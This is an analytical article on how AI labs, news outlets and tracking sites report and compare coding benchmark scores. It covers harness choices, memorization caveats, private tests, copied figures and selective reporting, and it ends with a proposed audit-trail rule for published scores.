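At least two sites look for such changes. AI Stupid Level runs coding tests on Claude Fable 5.1 six times a day, a reasoning test and a tool-use test once a day, and a short check every hour. This costs $38.65 a day, including $26.59 for the reasoning test. Each coding run costs $1.08, less than a tenth of the cost of running Fable 5.1 on a single Coding Agent Index task. Tests that cheap can detect an outage or a sudden drop, but they could easily miss a decline on jobs that take hours.

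LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* uses people's votes instead. After a three-day warm-up, it takes a model's ratings over 21 days as a baseline, then reports how far the model has moved from it. It measures this change in σ, the size of an ordinary fluctuation, and LLM Stats calls a change of 1σ significant. This is a low threshold, because if the fluctuations follow a normal curve, about a third of unchanged models will be at least 1σ from their baseline on any given day. Ratings built on votes can also fall because stronger competitors have arrived. And since the baseline begins after launch, this method can't show whether a lab gave early testers a better model than it gave its customers.

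Neither site's method can show by itself that a company has weakened a model. So far, the reruns with the clearest results have revealed faults in the testing. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose when it upgraded its harness, and Akita's reruns improved the results for Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. SWE-rebench reran MiniMax M2 through MiniMax's own service because OpenRouter didn't support caching for the model, and caching affects the cost of a run.

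SWE-rebench can't easily detect changes in a model, because its tasks change too. A fixed test such as Aider's works better, even if the models have seen the exercises, because each model's score is compared only with its own earlier scores. Repeating Aider's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet once a month would have cost about $440 a year at the price of the first run.

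## How labs, journalists and tracking sites report results

Benchmark maintainers usually publish a score with the harness, the effort setting and the cost, and sometimes a margin of error. Labs, news sites and tracking sites leave out many of these details when they repeat the score. Labs also choose which outside tests to quote and which competitors to list beside their own models.

### Two launches in April 2026

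Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Both companies ran their new models on tests that outsiders had built.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opens with a table of nine tests, and an OpenAI model has the best score on all nine. In the full tables at the end of the page, Claude Opus 4.7 leads on SWE-Bench Pro, with 64.3% to GPT-5.5's 58.6%, and also on a test of tool use and a test of financial analysis. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but a reader who stopped at the first table would miss them. Between the tables, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 solved more SWE-Bench Pro tasks than "previous models". Its lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.9 points, or about seven of the 731 public tasks, and that lead is half the standard error of either score.

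On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first table lists GPT-5.5 at 82.7% and Opus 4.7 at 69.4%, a gap of 13 points. Anthropic ran this test "with thinking disabled", according to a footnote in its announcement, while OpenAI ran its models at the "xhigh" effort setting. If OpenAI took the 69.4% from Anthropic, as seems likely, it compared a model that reasoned at length with one that didn't. Anthropic chose that setup, so OpenAI didn't treat it unfairly, but the 13-point gap doesn't show how far apart the models were.

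Footnotes can also make a company's new model look worse. Anthropic improved its harness for CyberGym, a security test, and raised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6 to 73.8. OpenAI's table gives Opus 4.7 a score of 73.1 on that test. Compared with the old score, Opus 4.7 would have seemed 6.5 points better than Opus 4.6 rather than 0.7 points worse.

News reports differed in how much they said about the source and limits of labs' benchmark scores. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) attributed the comparison with other models to Anthropic's own chart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* stated the SWE-Bench Pro scores as facts. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* went through OpenAI's tables and warned that several tests had no scores for competing models.

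### The notes about memorization

OpenAI and Anthropic both attached a warning to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI marked the test with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", as Ganhotra quotes it. Anthropic wrote that its screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version.

Ganhotra cites Anthropic's note as evidence that labs know about the problem and report the scores anyway. He leaves out the next sentence, where Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when it excluded every problem that showed signs of memorization.

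The note still doesn't give the number of flagged problems or the scores on the rest, and it compares Opus 4.7 only with Anthropic's previous model. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 tasks. Memorization could explain all of that lead if Anthropic flagged 200 tasks, but not if it flagged only ten.

Each note also suited the company that wrote it. Anthropic was ahead on the test and reassured readers about its progress. OpenAI, which had recommended the test only two months earlier, was behind and gave readers a reason to discount the result.

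### Tests that only their owners can run

The second coding test in OpenAI's opening table is Expert-SWE, which OpenAI built and keeps private. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, and the table has no results for other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If there were 100, the standard error of each score would be about 4.5 points, about as large as the 4.6-point improvement.

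Anthropic's announcement has a similar chart from an internal coding test, which compares Opus 4.7 only with Opus 4.6. The announcement also quotes 28 customers. Anthropic chose which customers to quote but didn't run the private benchmarks that several of them cite. One customer reports that Opus 4.7 "lifted resolution by 13%" on 93 coding tasks. If that means 13 percentage points, Opus 4.7 solved about 12 more tasks than Opus 4.6, which is probably more than luck. If it means 13% more tasks than before, and Opus 4.6 had solved half of the 93, the gain is only about six tasks, which could easily be luck.

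Another customer in the announcement is Cursor, whose private test, CursorBench, appears in several companies' promotions. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that Cursor traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave the agent, so each task pairs a real request with a known solution. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one consisting of an error report and the word "fix". AI agents grade the results. Based on controlled experiments on live traffic, Jain also reports that CursorBench rankings match Cursor users' experience better than public benchmarks do.

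Those are better reasons for Cursor to use the test than for anyone else to trust it, because Cursor's own model, Composer, competes on it. On its page, Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model alongside its own. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a number of independent coding tests, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. Composer's lead over Opus 4.7 depended on those settings. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Composer scored 63.2% and Opus 61.6% by default, but Opus reached 64.8% at a higher setting.

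The name "CursorBench" also covers several versions. In Anthropic's April announcement, Cursor's chief executive said Opus 4.7 scored more than 70%. A month later, Cursor had moved to version 3.1, which had harder tasks, and the same model scored 61.6% to 64.8%. Anyone who compared Composer's 63.2% with the April figure would have thought Composer was well behind Opus 4.7.

### Elon Musk and Grok 4.6

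On 21 August 2026 Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, announced on X that Grok 4.6 had the top score on CursorBench. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reproduced the post along with the table it quoted:

| Model | CursorBench 3.2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70.8% | $2.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | $8.23 |
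| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | $5.69 |

A lead of 0.3 points doesn't show which model is better. The costs are much more informative, since a developer could run six Grok tasks for the price of one Fable 5 task. 24/7 Wall St. sensibly put the price in its headline, and also cautioned that companies' benchmark claims deserve scrutiny.

Grok 4.6 did less well on Cognition's FrontierCode. In early October, LLM Reference ranked it ninth on the 100-task set, with a score of at most 49.3%. At least four of the models above it came out after Musk's post, so it would have ranked higher in August. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 were already available then, and both scored at least 4 points more than Grok. That gap could also be luck. Together, the two tests suggest that Grok 4.6 was close to the best models, though not first, and much cheaper.

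Musk may not have had the FrontierCode score in August, but he had reason to mention that Cursor wasn't a neutral tester. In May, Cursor had announced joint work with SpaceXAI, Grok's developer. LLM Reference notes that Cursor attached a disclosure to its results for Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6's predecessor, because that model's training data gave it an advantage.

### Scores copied from table to table

When companies report competitors' scores, they often use numbers that someone else produced. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the numbers in four launch announcements from one week in September 2026. Google and Meta both took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row repeated four of Anthropic's figures and one of Google's.

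The four companies reported these DeepSWE scores for their own models:

| Model | Launch score on DeepSWE |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |

The figures come from separate runs in different setups, although they look like one ranking. Marie does not object to quoting a published score if the source is clear and the setup is the same. The comparison is unfair when a company tunes the setup for its new model and uses an older or lower-effort result for a competitor.

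In other tests from that week, two companies reported very different scores for the same model. On AutomationBench, a test of AI agents, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies scored Opus 5 higher, but a site that took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol about 20 points ahead.

### One column, many harnesses

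In June 2026, Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) counted the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard run by the tracking site LLM Stats. Of the 100 scores, 99 came from the models' developers, and the site marked only one as independently verified. Developers' scores can still be accurate. Vals AI measured 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, the same score the leaderboard listed. But the leaderboard ranked all the results in a single column even though the developers had chosen their own harnesses.

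The gap between two scores in such a column has two parts:

gap in scores = gap between the models + gap between the harnesses

If the second part is larger and favors the weaker model, that model ranks first. For example, in the Center for AI Safety's runs of SWE-Bench Pro with a bare terminal, GPT-5.4 was about a point behind Claude Opus 4.5. A column that used GPT-5.4's Codex score instead would put it 3 points ahead. Digital Applied reports that Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2% and 55.4% across three agents, so its rank would depend on which score the site used.

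Sites that republish FrontierCode scores leave out different details. Cognition publishes a score and a pass rate. Epoch AI charts only the score, at each model's best effort setting, and lists the harness in a downloadable file. LLM Reference shows the harness beside every score: SWE-2 ran in Devin, GPT-6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in its developer's own tool. LLM Stats listed only Claude Fable 5 on its FrontierCode page and described it as leading the leaderboard, although Cognition had tested several models at launch.

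### Errors in retelling

Digital Applied's article warning about misleading scores makes a misleading comparison between two different models. It reports a "17.3-point gap" between Anthropic's SWE-Bench Pro scores and Scale AI's standardized ones. The higher figure, 69.2%, is the launch score of Claude Opus 4.8, while the lower one, 51.9%, is Scale AI's result for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's launch score for Opus 4.6 was 53.4%, so the gap for the same model is 1.5 points. The other 15.8 points are the difference between the two models' launch scores, and much of that may be real progress.

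A finding can also become a little more exaggerated each time someone repeats it. OpenAI's February audit found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently. Jain summarized this as nearly 60% of "unsolved problems" having flawed tests, although o3 may have solved some of them some of the time. Digital Applied said more than 60% were "unsolvable as written", although the best models had already passed some of them.

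Willison made a simpler mistake in reporting the official board's February 2026 run. He first wrote that it covered the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench, then left that text in place and added a correction below it saying the run used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench confirms the smaller number. The error is easy to make because one website hosts both sets, but it affects how precise the scores are. A score of 76% has a standard error of 0.9 points on 2,294 tasks and 1.9 points on 500, so Claude Opus 4.5's lead of 1.2 points over Opus 4.6 would be weak evidence on the larger set and is weaker still on the smaller one.

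### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI has directly tested whether labs report higher scores than outsiders find. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model for which it had its own result. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
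| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. The result, z, is significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Maverick, z is 2.8 / 2.8 = 1.0. None of the eight models came close to either threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

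The test is more lenient than it looks. Epoch AI's standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so a lab could have added 4 points to its score without a significant result. Most of that error comes from the choice of questions, which can't explain a difference between the labs' results and Epoch AI's because both used the same questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, this source alone gives a score of 73.2% a standard error of 3.1 points, close to the 3.2 that Epoch AI lists. A stricter test would compare the differences with the variation between repeated runs.

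It would probably still find little, because the differences are small. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. The remaining seven reported scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, which might come from slightly better settings.

The gap could be larger on coding benchmarks, where labs can tune the harness, than on GPQA, which consists of questions and answers. For each of 49 models, LLM Stats combines the self-reported coding results into one number and the independent evidence, which includes votes by its own visitors, into another. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.79. The self-reported results for the nine OpenAI models and the nine Anthropic models are, on average, almost exactly what the independent evidence predicts. Those for the four DeepSeek models and the four from Meituan, a Chinese technology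 company, are higher than predicted.

This method can't measure how much labs exaggerate overall. LLM Stats puts both numbers on a relative scale, so if every lab added 10 points to its scores, the correlation wouldn't change. The two numbers also come from different tests, so a model that is good at contest problems and bad at building web pages would look as if its maker had exaggerated its scores. LLM Stats describes the gaps as risk signals, not accusations.

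Comparing launch and outside scores for the same model on the same test avoids both problems. Outsiders have done this for several of the models covered so far:

| Test | Outside tester | Models | Launch score minus outside score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench team | 3 | 4.1 to 5.2 points | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Vals AI | 5 | 0 to 6.0 points | 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale Labs | 3 | −1.4 to 5.7 points | 1.9 |
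| SWE-Bench Pro | Center for AI Safety | 3 | −3.3 to 7.2 points | 1.4 |
| Aider polyglot | Aider's board | 4 | −13.8 to 0.5 points | −3.5 |

The launch score is higher in 11 of these 18 comparisons, lower in four and the same in three. The largest gap in a lab's favour is 7.2 points, for GPT-5.4 with a bare terminal, and it falls to 3 points in Codex. Some models appear in more than one row, and most are from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the table is weak evidence about smaller companies. For the big labs, it suggests that coding launch scores tend to be a few points high, about as much as the choice of harness can explain.

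### False scores and selective ones

A launch score can be false, meaning that nobody could reproduce it under the stated conditions. SWE-rebench lists some ways this could happen with SWE-bench. A team might report the share of tasks solved within several attempts as pass@1, report only the best of several runs, or let information from the hidden tests reach the model. Rerunning the same test is a good way to catch false scores, and reruns so far have found few of them.

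Rerunning a test doesn't reveal selective reporting, because the rerun confirms the reported score. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on ten tests, and luck decides each winner. The company's model will lead on at least three tests about 95% of the time. If the company announces only three of those wins, its model will look better than the rival even though every reported score is correct.

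Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch AI's. The model's Chatbot Arena rating was also real, but it came from a different version of the model. Meta's announcement didn't show how badly Maverick would do at editing code, which readers learned from Aider, a test Meta hadn't chosen. Outside testers who pick their own tests can therefore find things that even the most careful rerun of a lab's chosen tests would miss.

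### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra proposed a rule for published scores in November 2026, in an article that *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, has accepted. He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without knowing that some of the tests were unfair or that OpenAI had given up the benchmark. His rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and the trail should accompany the score wherever it goes. It would contain:

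- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit
- steps taken against leaked answers
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others

He wants the same for companies' internal tests. He also criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two audits without its verdict on each task.

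Some organisations could comply quickly. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's improvement holds without the flagged problems, so it must already have calculated those scores and would only need to publish them. OpenAI could release its verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, since the tasks are public. Scale AI has come closest: when it repaired SWE-Bench Pro, it reported what it removed, what it rewrote and how models did afterwards. For Expert-SWE, OpenAI could at least give the number of tasks, the margin of error and some competitors' scores without revealing any tasks.

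The rule has drawbacks. A developer who works alone, like Akita, couldn't spend as long on an audit as Scale AI did. Publishing the hidden requirements would also spoil some tasks, because a model that has read the required function names will pass tests it would otherwise have failed. A maintainer could avoid this by publishing the details only when it retires a task. Private benchmarks such as FrontierCode would need an outside auditor who agreed to keep the tasks secret. The second score would also be less precise, since halving the number of tasks raises the standard error by about 40%.

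Getting the record behind a score to readers may be harder than writing it. Ganhotra's quotation of Anthropic's note on memorization left out one sentence, and tracking sites often have room for only one number per model. Sites could easily link each score to the maintainer's page instead, as LLM Reference already does.

The rule also doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a lab could fully document every test it quotes and still leave out the ones on which a rival's model scored higher. To prevent that, labs would have to report results from the same set of outside tests at every launch and explain any change to the set.
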